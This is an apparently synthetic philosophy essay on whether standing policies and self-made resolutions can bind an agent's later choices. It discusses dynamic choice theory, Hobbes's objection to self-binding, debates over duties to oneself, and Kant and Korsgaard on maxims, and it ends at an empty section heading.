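# Whether an agent's standing policies can bind its own future choices

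## Four ways a decision made now can hold later

A standing policy is a decision about a class of future occasions, such as deciding never to lend money to friends or to answer letters the day they arrive. Moral philosophers, economists and decision theorists have asked what force such a decision has when one of those occasions arises, because the person who made it is then free to decide again.

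Suppose someone decides on Sunday evening to run every morning. She runs on Monday, but when her alarm goes off at six on Tuesday it is raining, and she would rather stay in bed. She can still do either, just as she could if she had never decided anything. Sunday's decision may have done nothing to Tuesday's choice, in which case she was only predicting or hoping on Sunday that she would run. If it did do something, it is hard to say what, because the rain and the warm bed are the same as they would have been without it, and nobody is waiting for her to show up.

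An act is a single thing done on one occasion, like Tuesday's run. A plan is an advance commitment to a particular course of action over time, such as three runs this week, four the next, and a race at the end of the month. A policy is a general commitment to act in a certain way whenever a certain kind of situation arises. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2005) treats a policy as an intention with general content, and also calls it a personal rule. His example is someone who intends to have only one glass of wine at dinner because a second spoils the evening's work.

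Decision theorists use "policy" more strictly, for a function from possible observations to acts. If O is the set of things the runner might observe on waking and A is the set of acts open to her, a policy is a function π: O → A. With three observations (dry, rain, ice) and two acts (run, stay in), there are 2³ = 8 policies. "Run every morning" assigns running to all three observations, while "run unless there is ice" assigns it only to dry and rain. What she is committed to on Tuesday therefore depends on which policy she adopted on Sunday. If she never thought about the weather, her decision didn't assign an act to every observation, and on Tuesday she has to choose one with no commitment to keep or break.

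"Maxim" is Kant's term for the principle on which a person acts. It joins an act to its circumstances and purpose, as in "when I wake, I will run, to keep my heart healthy." A policy in the decision theorist's sense is a function that leaves out the purpose, so two people can share a policy and act on different maxims.

### Prevention, incentive, reason, construction

Someone binds herself by prevention when she makes the later alternative physically unavailable, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. She binds herself by incentive when she leaves the alternative open but makes it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes an employee who keeps failing to save and signs up for a scheme that pays part of her wages into a retirement fund. Taking the money out carries a penalty, and leaving the scheme requires a month's notice.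 A promise to a friend can also make an alternative less attractive to someone who hates breaking promises.

Binding by reason is stranger because the earlier decision changes what the agent rationally ought to do without changing the options or the payoffs. On this view, the runner ought to get up on Tuesday, but she could reasonably have stayed in bed if she had decided nothing on Sunday.

In binding by construction, the agent's makeup ensures that her way of deciding leads to the act her earlier policy prescribes. In an extreme example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Habit works more slowly. Richard Holton points out in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that a person who forces herself up at six every day for a run will probably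 end up doing it automatically.

Prevention and incentive are useful and fairly easy to understand. They change Tuesday's situation, and a person who responds to the changed situation is choosing in the ordinary way. But incentive can be hard to distinguish from reason. If the runner gets up because she badly wants to be someone who keeps her resolutions, she would lose something she wants by staying in bed, so the binding is by incentive. Holton considers this as an account of willpower and doubts it, partly because a desire for resoluteness strong enough to beat every temptation starts to look like a fetish. A defender of binding by reason has to claim more than that the runner has such a desire. A defender of binding by construction has to show only that she will get up, not that she has any reason to, and this may make her merely predictable rather than committed.

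### One small tree, three styles of choice

Theorists draw problems of this kind as decision trees, which run from left to right in time. Lotito sets out the conventions in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, a survey of the field. A square marks a point where the agent chooses, a circle marks a chance event, and the tips of the branches are outcomes. A plan specifies a choice at each square, covering every possible result of the chance events. If the tree has no circles, a plan picks out a single path from the start to an outcome.

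The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses a small decision tree in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). At the start of her coffee break, a woman can watch an episode of a television show or not. If she watches one, she can then stop or watch another.

```
start of break            after one episode

[ ]--- watch nothing ------------------------> none
 |
 +---- watch one -------> [ ]--- stop -------> one
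                           |
                           +---- watch more -> two
```

If she watches no episodes, she finishes her work but has a boring break. If she watches one, she has a good break and still finishes. If she watches two, she doesn't finish. At the start of the break, she prefers one episode to none and none to two. After the first episode, she prefers two to one and one to none. After a second, she would return to her original ranking and wish she had stopped at one. She is certain about the outcomes throughout.

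A naive chooser plans without foreseeing her later choices. She plans to watch one episode and then work because she likes that option best. When the episode ends, she prefers to watch another, so she does, and she ends up with the outcome she ranked last when she sat down.

A sophisticated chooser plans around her later choices by working backwards from the last one. She predicts that after one episode she would watch another, so she cannot plan on stopping at one. She prefers watching none to watching two, so she watches none and has a boring break.

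A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it. She watches one episode and stops, even though by then she would rather keep watching. Edward McClennen formalized this approach and defends it as rational.

The sophisticated chooser ends up with no episode, even though at every moment, including the moment of temptation, she prefers one episode to none. Thoma describes the intuition that giving up the first episode is like paying for a commitment device she wouldn't need if she could stop after one. But stopping would mean acting against her preference at the time, which is also a mistake on the usual understanding of instrumental rationality as acting well by one's own preferences.

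An agent is dynamically consistent if the choices she makes when the time comes match the plan she would choose in advance. Sophisticated and resolute agents meet this condition because they do what they planned, but naive agents do not.

Separability requires a choice at a later point to depend only on what can still happen from that point. If the woman faced the second square as a new problem, with the preferences she has at that moment but no earlier plan, she would watch another episode. Separability requires her to make the same choice when she reaches that square partway through the tree. The naive viewer does, and the sophisticated viewer expects that she would. The resolute viewer violates separability because she stops at the second square, where she would have continued if she had started there.

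The problem with sophisticated choice goes beyond this decision tree, because it fails a condition that Lotito, following McClennen, identifies. Suppose the woman could press a button at the start of her break that would carry out the whole plan of watching one episode and then stopping. A sophisticated chooser would press it, but without the button she rejects the same plan, with the same outcome, because carrying it out would require a later choice of her own.

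| Style | Episodes watched | Dynamic consistency | Separability | Judges a plan alike with or without the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | two | no | yes | yes |
| Sophisticated | none | yes | yes | no |
| Resolute | one | yes | no | yes |

When preferences shift as hers do, each style requires giving something up. Anyone who thinks a decision can bind by reason has to give up separability, because on that view a past decision matters to a later choice even though it hasn't changed the remaining options or their payoffs.

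### Can she, should she, and is she committed at all?

It is easy to run together three questions about the runner in bed on Tuesday.

Whether she can keep to her policy is a matter of psychology. Holton thinks people manage it largely by refusing to reconsider. Reconsidering a resolution means opening it up to change, even if one doesn't end up revising it. He compares doing this under strong temptation to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. He draws on Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could ring a bell at any time to get one cookie, or wait for an adult to come in and get two. Children who could see either reward did far worse than children who could see neither. Those who waited well covered their eyes, sang to themselves or, in one case, took a nap.

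Experimenters have also tried to count how many people choose in each style, with differing results. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007), by John Hey and Lotito, found that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and that very few were sophisticated. In another experiment, where subjects made two decisions about allocating a sum of money with a random event in between, Hey found a resolute majority, a significant minority of sophisticated choosers and few naive ones. So many people seem to behave resolutely in a laboratory. However, dividing up money is very different from refusing a cigarette, and I would not rely much on this evidence in the runner's case.

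 These experiments are, in other words, weak evidence about what she will do at six in the morning.

Strength of will does not settle whether it is rational to keep to a policy when breaking it looks better. Holton imagines a man who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. After a day he is extremely thirsty. He may well be able to hold out, but doing so would be mere stubbornness. Bratman's diner is a harder case. When offered a second glass, she ranks two glasses above one on this occasion, but she still ranks a general pattern of one glass above a pattern of two. Her rule requires her to refuse, but theorists commonly hold that she should follow her present ranking and drink. Bratman thinks it can sometimes be rational to follow the rule instead, but he accepts that giving it priority would normally be "policy worship".

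The remaining question is whether someone who can withdraw a commitment at will is committed at all. Acting against a commitment breaks it only while it holds, and releasing someone from a commitment cancels it. If the runner had promised a friend that she would run, only the friend could release her. But she promised only herself, so it seems she can lie in bed on Tuesday, declare the rule cancelled, and have broken nothing. Hobbes concluded that a person cannot be bound only to himself.

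Willpower does not answer Hobbes, since a woman who has run every morning for thirty years may have been free to cancel her rule on any of those mornings. Showing that it would be foolish to cancel does not obviously answer him either, because people have the power to do foolish things. The problem is harder on Holton's own account, in which fully reconsidering a resolution already suspends it. The runner's resolution then holds her only until she seriously asks whether to keep it.

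### News, temptation and benefits already in hand

Some changes of mind don't threaten a policy. If the runner learns on Tuesday that she has a stress fracture, she should stay in, and every account allows this. Lotito builds the exception into dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to carry out her plan unless she gets new information or makes an involuntary error.

Rain is a harder case than a fracture. If it rains one morning in three where she lives, she knew on Sunday that some mornings would be rainy. When she finds at six that it is raining, she learns nothing about whether the policy was a good one.

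In temptation, the agent's preference changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one mechanism. People discount future rewards, so as a small reward gets close, they can come to value it more than a larger, later one, even though they always preferred the larger one from a distance. A warm bed now can outweigh fitness that is months away, even when the agent has learned nothing new about the bed.

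People with a strong desire are also good at finding new information that supports giving in to it. For Holton, someone who drops a resolution because she has become convinced that it rested on a false premise does not show weakness of will, even if her conviction is unreasonable. She does show it if the conviction was produced by the desire she had resolved to resist. For example, a runner who becomes convinced at six on a wet morning that running is bad for the knees should suspect that the belief comes from her desire to skip the run.

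A person can also change course because they already have what the commitment was meant to get them. Thoma discusses an example of Hume's in which two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. Each would most like to be helped without helping in return, and ranks mutual help second, working alone third, and helping without being helped last. The farmer whose crop ripens first promises to return the favour, but once his harvest is in, keeping the promise would mean work with no further benefit to him. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, so both work alone, though each would prefer mutual help. A single person can face the same problem. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays someone for intending to drink something unpleasant tomorrow, and the money arrives before the time to drink it.

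The farmer's case differs from the television viewer's temptation because he ranks the outcomes the same way throughout. By that ranking, a farmer does better if people can believe his promises. The viewer's ranking changes during the break. At the start, she thinks it best to stop after one episode, but once she has watched the first episode, she no longer does. Thoma concludes that even a successful argument for keeping one's word to a neighbour does not carry over to resisting temptation, so long as the agent's own preferences are the standard of success.

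## The objection that whoever binds himself can release himself

Hobbes reached his conclusion while writing about kings and assemblies. In *Of Civil Laws*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of his own commonwealth:

1. The sovereign has the power to make laws and to repeal them.
2. So when a law troubles him, he can free himself from it by repealing it.
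3. Anyone who can be free whenever he likes is free already.
4. So the sovereign was free of the law even before he repealed it.

Hobbes then extends the argument to everyone. Nobody can be bound to himself, "because he that can bind, can release".

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Hobbes states without defending. The extension is also doubtful, at least as he words it, because in an ordinary promise one person binds herself and another holds the power to release her. But Hobbes needs only the case where the runner commits herself to herself alone, and there she holds both the power to bind and the power to release.

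Kant, in the *Doctrine of the elements of ethics*, a part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), finds two apparent contradictions in the idea of a duty to oneself. The first is that having a duty is passive and imposing one is active, so a person with a duty to himself would be active and passive in the same relation. The second is that whoever imposes an obligation can always release the other party, so a person who imposes one on himself is not bound at all. Kant replies that without duties to oneself there would be no duties of any kind, because a person recognises an obligation to others only when his own reason puts him under it. He says the contradiction arises if the "I" that binds and the "I" that is bound are understood in the same sense. This reply concerns a law that comes from practical reason, which nobody can repeal, so it does not show that the runner is bound by a rule she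 made up herself.

The modern version comes from Marcus Singer's article *On Duties to Oneself* (1959). Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), sets out its three claims:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and so release A.
3. No one can release himself from an obligation.

Suppose the runner has a duty to herself to run. By the first claim she has a right against herself, and by the second she can waive that right and so release herself from the duty. But by the third claim she can't release herself, so she never had the duty. Singer draws the same conclusion about promises to oneself. In his view, people who say "I promised myself" are only expressing how determined they are.

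### Duties that nobody can waive

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, also by Muñoz, the most popular reply among ethicists is that people cannot waive some of their duties to themselves. Kantians distinguish duties that another person can enforce, such as repaying a loan, from duties to care about something for the right reasons. A lender can cancel a loan, but my neighbours cannot stop mattering at will, so they cannot release me from a duty to love them because they matter. If duties to oneself are of the caring kind, the power of release does not apply to them. Muñoz objects that a duty nobody can demand or enforce is closer to moral advice.

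Standing policies face a simpler difficulty. The runner may well have a duty to look after her health that she can't waive, but she had it before Sunday, and she could fulfil it by swimming at noon. Only her decision singled out running at six, and she now wants to cancel that decision.

The philosopher Paul Schofield argues in *Duty to Self* that a person can waive a duty only from the right perspective, meaning roughly the wants, feelings and interests she has when the consequences reach her. Muñoz discusses the book in his *Review of Duty to Self, by Paul Schofield*. On Schofield's view, a smoker cannot waive the complaint she will have when she is ill, because she does not yet have that perspective. Although she is the same person throughout, she has no more authority now to consent for her later perspective than for a stranger.

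Yuliya Kanygina's *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021) gives a case where comparing a person's perspectives one at a time, as Schofield seems to require, goes wrong. An operation would cause her 100 units of pain now and prevent 600 units later, spread evenly over ten future perspectives. Anyone thinking about her life as a whole would have the operation. But the present perspective would bear 100 units of pain if she had it, and each later one would bear only 60 if she didn't. The present perspective therefore has the strongest complaint, so having the operation would at most be generous of her. Schofield can reply that he has not said how demanding these duties are, but he would then have to explain why they are so much weaker than duties to other people.

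Even if he can, Sunday's decision makes no difference on his account. The runner at sixty could complain about a lazy Tuesday whether or not she had once adopted a rule. For the rule to matter, Tuesday's runner would have to owe the run to herself as she was on Sunday, and that person no longer exists to release her. By the same reasoning, a rule adopted at twenty would still hold at seventy because the twenty-year-old never cancelled it.

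### Bound until released

Muñoz rejects Singer's claim that no one can release himself. He follows G. A. Cohen, who pointed out in a critique of the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard that a lawmaker who can repeal a law is still bound by it until he does. Connie Rosati makes the same point about promises. If I am still bound to a friend who could release me at any moment but hasn't, I should also still be bound when I could release myself but haven't.

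Allen Habib (2009), in *Promises to the Self*, also defends self-promises. He describes an army paymaster who owes herself her wages just as she owes the other soldiers theirs, and he notes that most churches impose duties on their clergy while allowing priests to leave. In a passage quoted in the Prindle Institute's *New Year's Resolutions and The Problem of Self-Promising*, he adds that the possibility of release makes promising more flexible and useful. The paymaster example shows that one person can be both debtor and creditor, and she could even decline the money. But the army's rules created the debt, so her case is weak evidence that anyone can create an obligation to herself just by deciding to.

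Rosati thinks that people who make promises to themselves risk their authority over themselves, so that someone who breaks her resolutions undermines her own confidence that her decisions settle anything. This is plausible, but the prospect of losing that confidence binds the runner by incentive, as a fine for staying in bed would.

Muñoz also tests Hobbes's principle in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p means that p is permissible, the principle becomes ◊◊p → ◊p, meaning that whatever it is permissible to make permissible is already permissible. His counterexample is a law against birthday cakes that lets people petition for an exception.

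```
w1: no petition, no cake
      |
      v
w2: petition, no cake
      |
      v
w3: petition, cake
```

An arrow from one situation to another means that the law in the first permits what happens in the second. In w2 the person has his exception, so he may bake. In w1 he may petition for the exception, so he may make baking permissible. But no arrow runs from w1 to w3, where he bakes, so in w1 he may not bake. If p is "he bakes a cake", then ◊◊p is true in w1 but ◊p is false.

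So Hobbes's principle is not a truth of logic. But the model depends on w2, where the person has obtained his exception and has not yet used it. It is less clear that the runner passes through such a stage, since she may simply turn over and go back to sleep.

### Keys to one's own handcuffs

Schofield objects that a person with a waivable duty to herself is like a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. She decides whether the duty constrains her, so her position is very different from that of someone who owes something to another person.

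Muñoz concedes a good deal to this objection because he accepts a principle he calls Stability, on which a reason against doing something cannot depend on one's not doing it. If the runner waives her duty by deciding to stay in bed, the duty survives only on the mornings when she runs anyway, so it gives her no reason to run. At most she has a reason not to stay in bed without waiving the duty. Muñoz thinks that duties to obliging friends work the same way. If I have promised you a lift from the airport and know you would happily release me, I have a reason not to abandon you there, but the promise gives me no reason to drive rather than phone and ask to be released.

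This defence keeps the duty but gives up the claim that the duty provides a reason to act. That may be enough for a theory of rights, but it means that Sunday's decision does not change what the runner ought to do on Tuesday.

In *Binding Oneself*, Janis David Schaab argues that a duty has to give reasons, and he begins with an example of self-blame. Francis, a painter, finishes his masterpiece, hears his contemptuous brother mock it, and destroys it to win the brother's approval. Afterwards he blames himself. In Schaab's view, this self-blame makes no sense if Francis waived his duty to himself by destroying the painting and the duty never gave him a reason not to. The example is persuasive only for someone who already believes that Francis wronged himself. Singer could say that Francis simply acted foolishly and regrets it.

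Schaab's reply about the airport is better. The driver's duty ends if he phones first and his friend agrees, but not if he simply fails to turn up. The duty depends on his not seeking release, not on his compliance, so Stability does not rule it out as a reason.

He then argues that people cannot always release themselves at will. On his view, people owe some duties to themselves as occupants of a particular role. A man who wants to play video games may owe it to himself as a philosopher to work on his paper. He cannot waive that duty just because he wants to play, since that desire does not count from the philosopher's point of view.

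Schaab supports this with a series of cases for readers who accept duties to a future self. In the first, the man's future self could demand that he work on the paper but has no way to contact him. In the second, the future self can travel back in time to release him, and in the third, can release him by telepathy. Neither change seems to make the duty less binding as long as the future self has not released him. In the last case, the demand comes from the man's present perspective as a philosopher, and the release would have to come from there too. Schaab sees no relevant difference between this case and the telepathy case.

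The gamer cannot make his future self send the message, but he can start thinking as a philosopher whenever he likes, and perhaps persuade himself. Schaab can answer that this counts only if the philosopher's own concerns support it. But then the gamer seems to be bound mainly by those concerns. Kanygina raises a similar worry when she asks what makes the demand of a particular role legitimate. She allows that Schaab has an attractive answer where the demand rests on a commitment the person has made, but then the force of the commitment needs explaining.

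### Release and breach

All of this assumes that releasing oneself from a commitment differs from breaking it. The difference is easy to see between two people. If the runner's friend texts at half past five to say "don't bother", the runner is free. If the friend only says at nine, after the runner has missed the run, that it doesn't matter, the friend has forgiven a broken promise. A release has to come from the friend, and before the promise is broken.

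When only one person is involved, the second test can't be used and the first is hard to apply. In *Wronging Oneself*, Muñoz and Nathaniel Baron-Schmitt say that pinching one's own arm is like pinching someone who has agreed to it, because a person normally consents to whatever she decides to do. If the same holds for resolutions, the runner consents to staying in bed by choosing to stay there. She would then normally release herself from her rule whenever she acted against it, and so would almost never break it.

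If the runner gets up on Wednesday because of her rule, she evidently didn't cancel it on Tuesday. But she might have excused herself from Tuesday's run without cancelling the rule, just as a lender can excuse one monthly payment without cancelling the loan. Her conduct on Wednesday therefore doesn't show whether she broke the rule on Tuesday or made an exception to it.

Kanygina argues that a person can release herself from a duty only if she does so autonomously, meaning that she endorses her choice on reflection. This is the same standard that applies to consent, which does not release anyone if it is given while drunk or confused. In her example, two people inject themselves with the same risky experimental drug. Bob, an insecure medical student, does it in a fit of bravado to impress his colleagues, against his own considered judgment. Saloni, the leading scientist on the project, does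 it because she believes she is one test away from a breakthrough and has decided that the risk is worth taking. Saloni releases herself from a duty not to cause herself gratuitous harm, while Bob violates that duty.

This gives a usable distinction between release and breach, and it fits the runner who stays in bed while wishing she wouldn't. It is less helpful for a person who calmly sees no further point in doing what he decided. In the toxin puzzle, a man who already has his money can reflect as long as he likes and still endorse not drinking the toxin. Kanygina does not claim that autonomy is always enough for release, so she could hold that he remains bound, but she would need some other reason for saying so.

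### A resolution on 12 January

Suppose a man resolves on New Year's Day not to use his phone after 9 p.m. At 10 p.m. on 12 January, he is bored and the phone is on the table. Whether he can break his resolution depends on what it takes to release himself from it.

| What he does at ten | No conditions | Deliberate act | One day's notice | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the phone without thinking | release | breach | breach | breach |
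| Writes "cancelled" out of boredom, then picks it up | release | release | breach | breach |
| Learns from a neighbour that his sister is in hospital, writes "cancelled", then picks it up | release | release | breach | release |

If releasing himself takes a deliberate act, he can at least break the resolution by being careless. But once he notices what he is doing, he can write one word and carry on. Muñoz's concession applies almost exactly here. The man has a reason to write the word before touching the phone, but no reason to leave the phone alone. Having to write it might embarrass him into stopping, but then his incentive to stop is the embarrassment rather than the resolution.

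A waiting period binds an agent more firmly than a rule he can cancel at once. If cancelling takes a day to come into effect, a cancellation written at ten o'clock cannot free him that night, and a temptation that lasts an hour will pass before the notice expires. The delay is too rigid when his sister is in hospital, although he could make an exception for emergencies. A greater problem is that he made the notice requirement himself. If he can drop it immediately, he only has to write two cancellations instead of one. If dropping it also takes a day's notice, the same question arises about that second requirement. An employee whose retirement scheme requires a month's notice cannot escape this way, because somebody else runs the scheme.

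Requiring a reason for release fits ordinary judgment best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hill finds nothing troubling about release when unexpected information supports it. In Schaab's example, someone promises herself to save for a laptop, then gets a pay rise that lets her buy it at once. She can drop the promise without cheating. On 12 January, the news from the hospital is such a reason, but boredom is not, because the man knew on New Year's Day that he would sometimes be bored.

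This condition, that release requires a good reason, also avoids the regress, provided it is part of what release is and the man cannot repeal it. But the resolution makes no difference if any reason that would have justified using the phone without it also justifies cancelling it. For the resolution to bind, some reasons must be good enough to justify using the phone had he never made it, but not good enough to justify release. Claiming that such reasons exist amounts to claiming that his past decision changes what he ought to do, so someone who doubts that a decision can do this will also doubt the condition.

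### What a parliament can do to itself

A policy need not be a promise, and the runner might say she never claimed to owe herself anything. Singer's argument, which is about duties and rights, would then not apply to her, but Hobbes's still would, because he was writing about the power to make and repeal rules.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two ways a parliament might be sovereign. It might be able to make or repeal any law at every moment, in which case it cannot protect a statute from repeal by a later parliament. Or its unlimited power might include the power to limit itself, so that it could permanently give up its power to legislate on a subject. Both ideas are coherent, but no parliament can have both kinds of sovereignty. Hart thought the accepted rule in Britain gave Parliament the first kind.

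Hobbes assumes that a sovereign's power cannot be reduced, and in his objection to self-binding he assumes the same of an individual's authority. The runner has made no promise to anyone. If she has full authority on Tuesday to decide what to do that day, nothing she decided on Sunday can have reduced it. But if her authority on Sunday included the power to limit her authority on Tuesday, she may wake up on Tuesday with one fewer option that she can rationally choose.

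British law also distinguishes release from breach. When a new Act conflicts with an old one, courts generally treat the old one as repealed to that extent, even if the new Act never mentions it. Parliament does not break the old law by passing the new one, but a member of parliament who speeds does break the law, even though he helped make it and could vote to change it. The runner both makes her policy and is subject to it, and when she stays in bed there is no record of whether she repealed the policy or broke it.

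The comparison fails in an important respect, because a parliament's ability to limit itself depends on what other people, such as judges and officials, accept. The runner has no court to rule that Tuesday's repeal was invalid. Anyone who claims that reason binds her therefore needs a standard of rationality that applies to her whether or not she accepts it at six in the morning.

Binding by prevention does not need such a standard. Ulysses can cancel his plan, but the ropes will still hold him. Incentives also still bind when somebody else collects the penalty, but a runner who fines herself by moving money into her own holiday fund can cancel both the run and the fine. Binding by construction withstands the objection to the extent that the agent's makeup stays the same when she changes her mind. A person who has run for thirty years may set out from habit before she remembers that she gave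 up running.

Hobbes's objection chiefly threatens the view that a past decision binds an agent by giving her a reason to act, and it is most damaging when her only supposed reason is that she decided. But a decision may matter because of some fact that she cannot change by cancelling it. Suppose she has decided to get up early, and she tends to choose badly when she reopens the question half asleep. Even if she can release herself from the decision, she may still have a reason to get up.

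## Maxims and self-legislation in Kant and Korsgaard

When the runner cancels her decision, she is still someone who makes decisions. Christine Korsgaard argues that nobody can have a will without acting on principles that apply beyond the present case. If Korsgaard is right, the runner has a commitment that does not rest on a promise to herself, so she cannot waive it as she might waive a promise. The argument depends on what Kant meant by a maxim.

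### What a maxim contains

In a note to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant defines a maxim as "the subjective principle of willing". The objective principle is the practical law, which holds for every rational being. He explains little more, so readers have to work from his examples.

Jon Mandle (2023), in *Maxims*, starts with Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper might do this to protect his reputation or because he thinks overcharging is wrong. He would act the same way in both cases, but most people would judge him differently. Mandle concludes that a maxim must include the act, the end, and what Kant calls the incentive, which is whatever the agent finds valuable about the act or the end. The prudent shopkeeper's full maxim would be something like "Whenever someone buys from me, I will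 charge the usual price, in order to keep the good name that brings me customers." The honest shopkeeper's would instead finish with "because charging more would be unjust".

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, gives a shorter example that fits the runner: "I will exercise in order to be healthy." In her view, a person has a reason to exercise once she wills health as her end, which means setting herself to bring it about. Wanting to be healthy does not by itself give her that reason.

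### Policies or principles of single acts

Many of Kant's examples of maxims are clearly policies. Matthias Hoesch and Martin Sticker (2021), in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, mention "let no insult pass unavenged" and the maxim of increasing one's wealth by every safe means. Derek Parfit thought moral philosophers should give up maxims of this kind. He did not object to a maxim that describes a single act and lists all the morally relevant features of the act and its situation.

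Parfit objects that policies can be mixed, meaning that a person can act both rightly and wrongly on the same policy. An egoist whose policy is to do whatever is best for himself may steal, but he also pays his debts and puts on a warm coat. Kant says it is wrong to act on a maxim that one could not will as a universal law. The egoist's maxim fails that test, so Kant's view seems to imply that he acts wrongly even when he puts on his coat.

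Hoesch and Sticker reply that there is something wrong with how the egoist acts even when the act is harmless. If he were about to take medicine for a cold and learned that a dying stranger needed the last dose, he would take it anyway. Parfit also describes a man who saves a child from a river in the hope of a reward, and who would have thrown the child in if that had paid better. Following the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, Hoesch and Sticker add that a reformed gangster can feel remorse for the person he was, including for things he would readily have done but never did. Parfit's approach does not explain this remorse because it assesses only acts.

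They accept that a harder problem remains, because knowing that a policy is bad does not settle which acts are permissible. They answer it with a version of the view that an act is permissible if some permissible maxim would allow it.

This is a good defence of judging policies morally, but it does little to help the runner. The rescuer's policy matters because of what it reveals about him now. Hoesch and Sticker would have him change it, so that he seeks rewards only when he can do so without violating anyone's rights. They do not argue that a person with a harmless policy has to keep it.

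Mandle reads maxims as causal laws, each limited to the one agent who is responsible for it. A current that carries a ship downstream would also have carried it if the ship had been red, but not if the crew had dropped anchor. Similarly, if the shopkeeper's maxim explains why he charged a child the fair price, he would also have charged it if the child had been taller or had come five minutes later. On this reading, every act has a maxim, whether or not the agent thought about one. An agent cannot be certain what her own maxim is, because she cannot observe what she would have done in other circumstances.

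If Mandle is right, the runner may find that her maxim was never what she thought. He says that a person who sincerely thinks she has adopted a maxim of beneficence, but never helps anyone, has not really adopted it. If she helps only occasionally, her commitment is weak, because she ranks it below too many others. By the same reasoning, a runner who stays in bed whenever it rains either has no maxim of running every morning or ranks it below comfort. What she does on Tuesday helps settle whether the principle she endorsed on Sunday was ever her maxim, so she cannot find out what she ought to do on Tuesday by asking what her maxim is.

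Kant admires people who hold to their principles. In his *Anthropology*, he describes character as a property of the will by which a person binds himself to principles he has "irrevocably" prescribed to himself. He even finds something to admire in the Roman dictator Sulla, whose principles were evil but firm, compared with people who fly about "like a swarm of gnats". But one can admire Sulla's firmness without thinking it would have been irrational for him to change his principles.

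In *Legislating the Moral Law*, Andrews Reath (1994) explains Kant's stronger claim that the rational will is subject to the moral law only because it gives itself that law. Every rational will gives itself the same law, so this claim, like Kant's defence of duties to oneself, does not extend to the runner's own rule about mornings.

### Why Korsgaard thinks a will needs a principle

Korsgaard's argument does not depend on settling the dispute between Parfit and his critics. Even a maxim that lists every relevant feature of Tuesday's choice describes a type of choice, so it would also apply to any other morning with the same features, though it would cover fewer mornings than "run every day".

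Her target is "particularistic willing", which means willing case by case, with no implication for any other case. Michael Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, examines the version in her book *Self-Constitution* (2009). Applied to the runner, the argument goes like this:

1. To act is to make oneself the cause of a movement and of what it brings about. When a doctor taps the runner's knee, her leg moves, but she has not moved it.
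2. On Tuesday she wants to run and also wants to stay in bed. If the stronger desire simply wins, she is a spectator at a fight between two forces inside her.
3. For the choice to be hers, she has to choose between the desires on some principle, and regard that principle as expressing herself. If she thought of it as a third force that happened to join one side, she would still be a spectator.
4. Suppose her principle applied to this choice alone. Nothing would then separate her from the desire she was acting on, and at the next choice nothing would separate her from the next desire. She would be "a mere heap" of unrelated impulses.
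5. A heap of impulses has no will. So anyone who wills anything does so on a principle that covers relevantly similar cases.

In a passage from *The Sources of Normativity* quoted in *Agency and Responsibility*, Korsgaard says that if she endorses acting a certain way now, she must also endorse it "on every relevantly similar occasion".

Korsgaard distinguishes this narrower conclusion from the moral law, which requires principles that all rational beings could act on together. To establish the moral law, she has to show that a person who values her own choices must also value other people's. Andrew Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, defends her approach but regards this as its most problematic premise. The runner doesn't need this premise, because only her own choices are at issue.

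In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard also draws on a shorter argument from Kant. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws, so the will needs a law. A free will cannot take its law from outside, so the law must be its own. This argument puts few limits on how complicated the law can be. "Run on dry mornings until March, then swim" is also a law, so the runner could satisfy the requirement with it.

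Korsgaard calls a principle "provisionally universal" when the agent holds it as covering every like case and is committed to revising it if she discovers an exception she had not foreseen. Suppose the runner's principle is to run every morning, and on Thursday she finds the road covered in ice. She had not considered ice, and she now sees that her principle was wrong as it stood. If she skips Thursday because of the ice, her revised principle also excuses her on icy mornings next week. A merely general rule, such as "usually run", would let her skip any morning without an explanation.

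### Can someone act on just one desire?

Garnett doubts the third and fourth steps. If the runner can step back from a desire and see it as a force acting on her, she can do the same with a principle. Korsgaard answers this kind of regress by arguing that some principles are constitutive of rational activity, so a person trying to act needs no further reason to follow them. But Garnett points out that Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing is supposed to establish that acting requires principles, so she cannot assume that here.

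He also uses an example from Harry Frankfurt. A mother has concluded that she has good reason to give up her child for adoption, but she cannot bring herself to sign the papers. She still thinks the reasons are good, but she sides with her desire to keep this child, without accepting any principle about what other mothers should do or what she would do with another child. She still seems to have acted.

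Korsgaard considers someone who tries to identify with a single desire by thinking "I am the one who acts on that incentive". She argues that "that incentive" can only mean "the one I am acting on now", which makes the thought empty. Garnett replies that the mother can recognise what kind of desire she has and still want only this instance of it to move her, just as her child may know that his blanket is a blanket and still refuse every other one.

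Garnett seems right about the mother. But the mother also has a home, habits and many settled principles, and one choice of this kind does not turn her into a heap of impulses. Korsgaard's argument is more plausible as a claim about a whole pattern of choices than about each choice separately.

### Cohen's lawmaker

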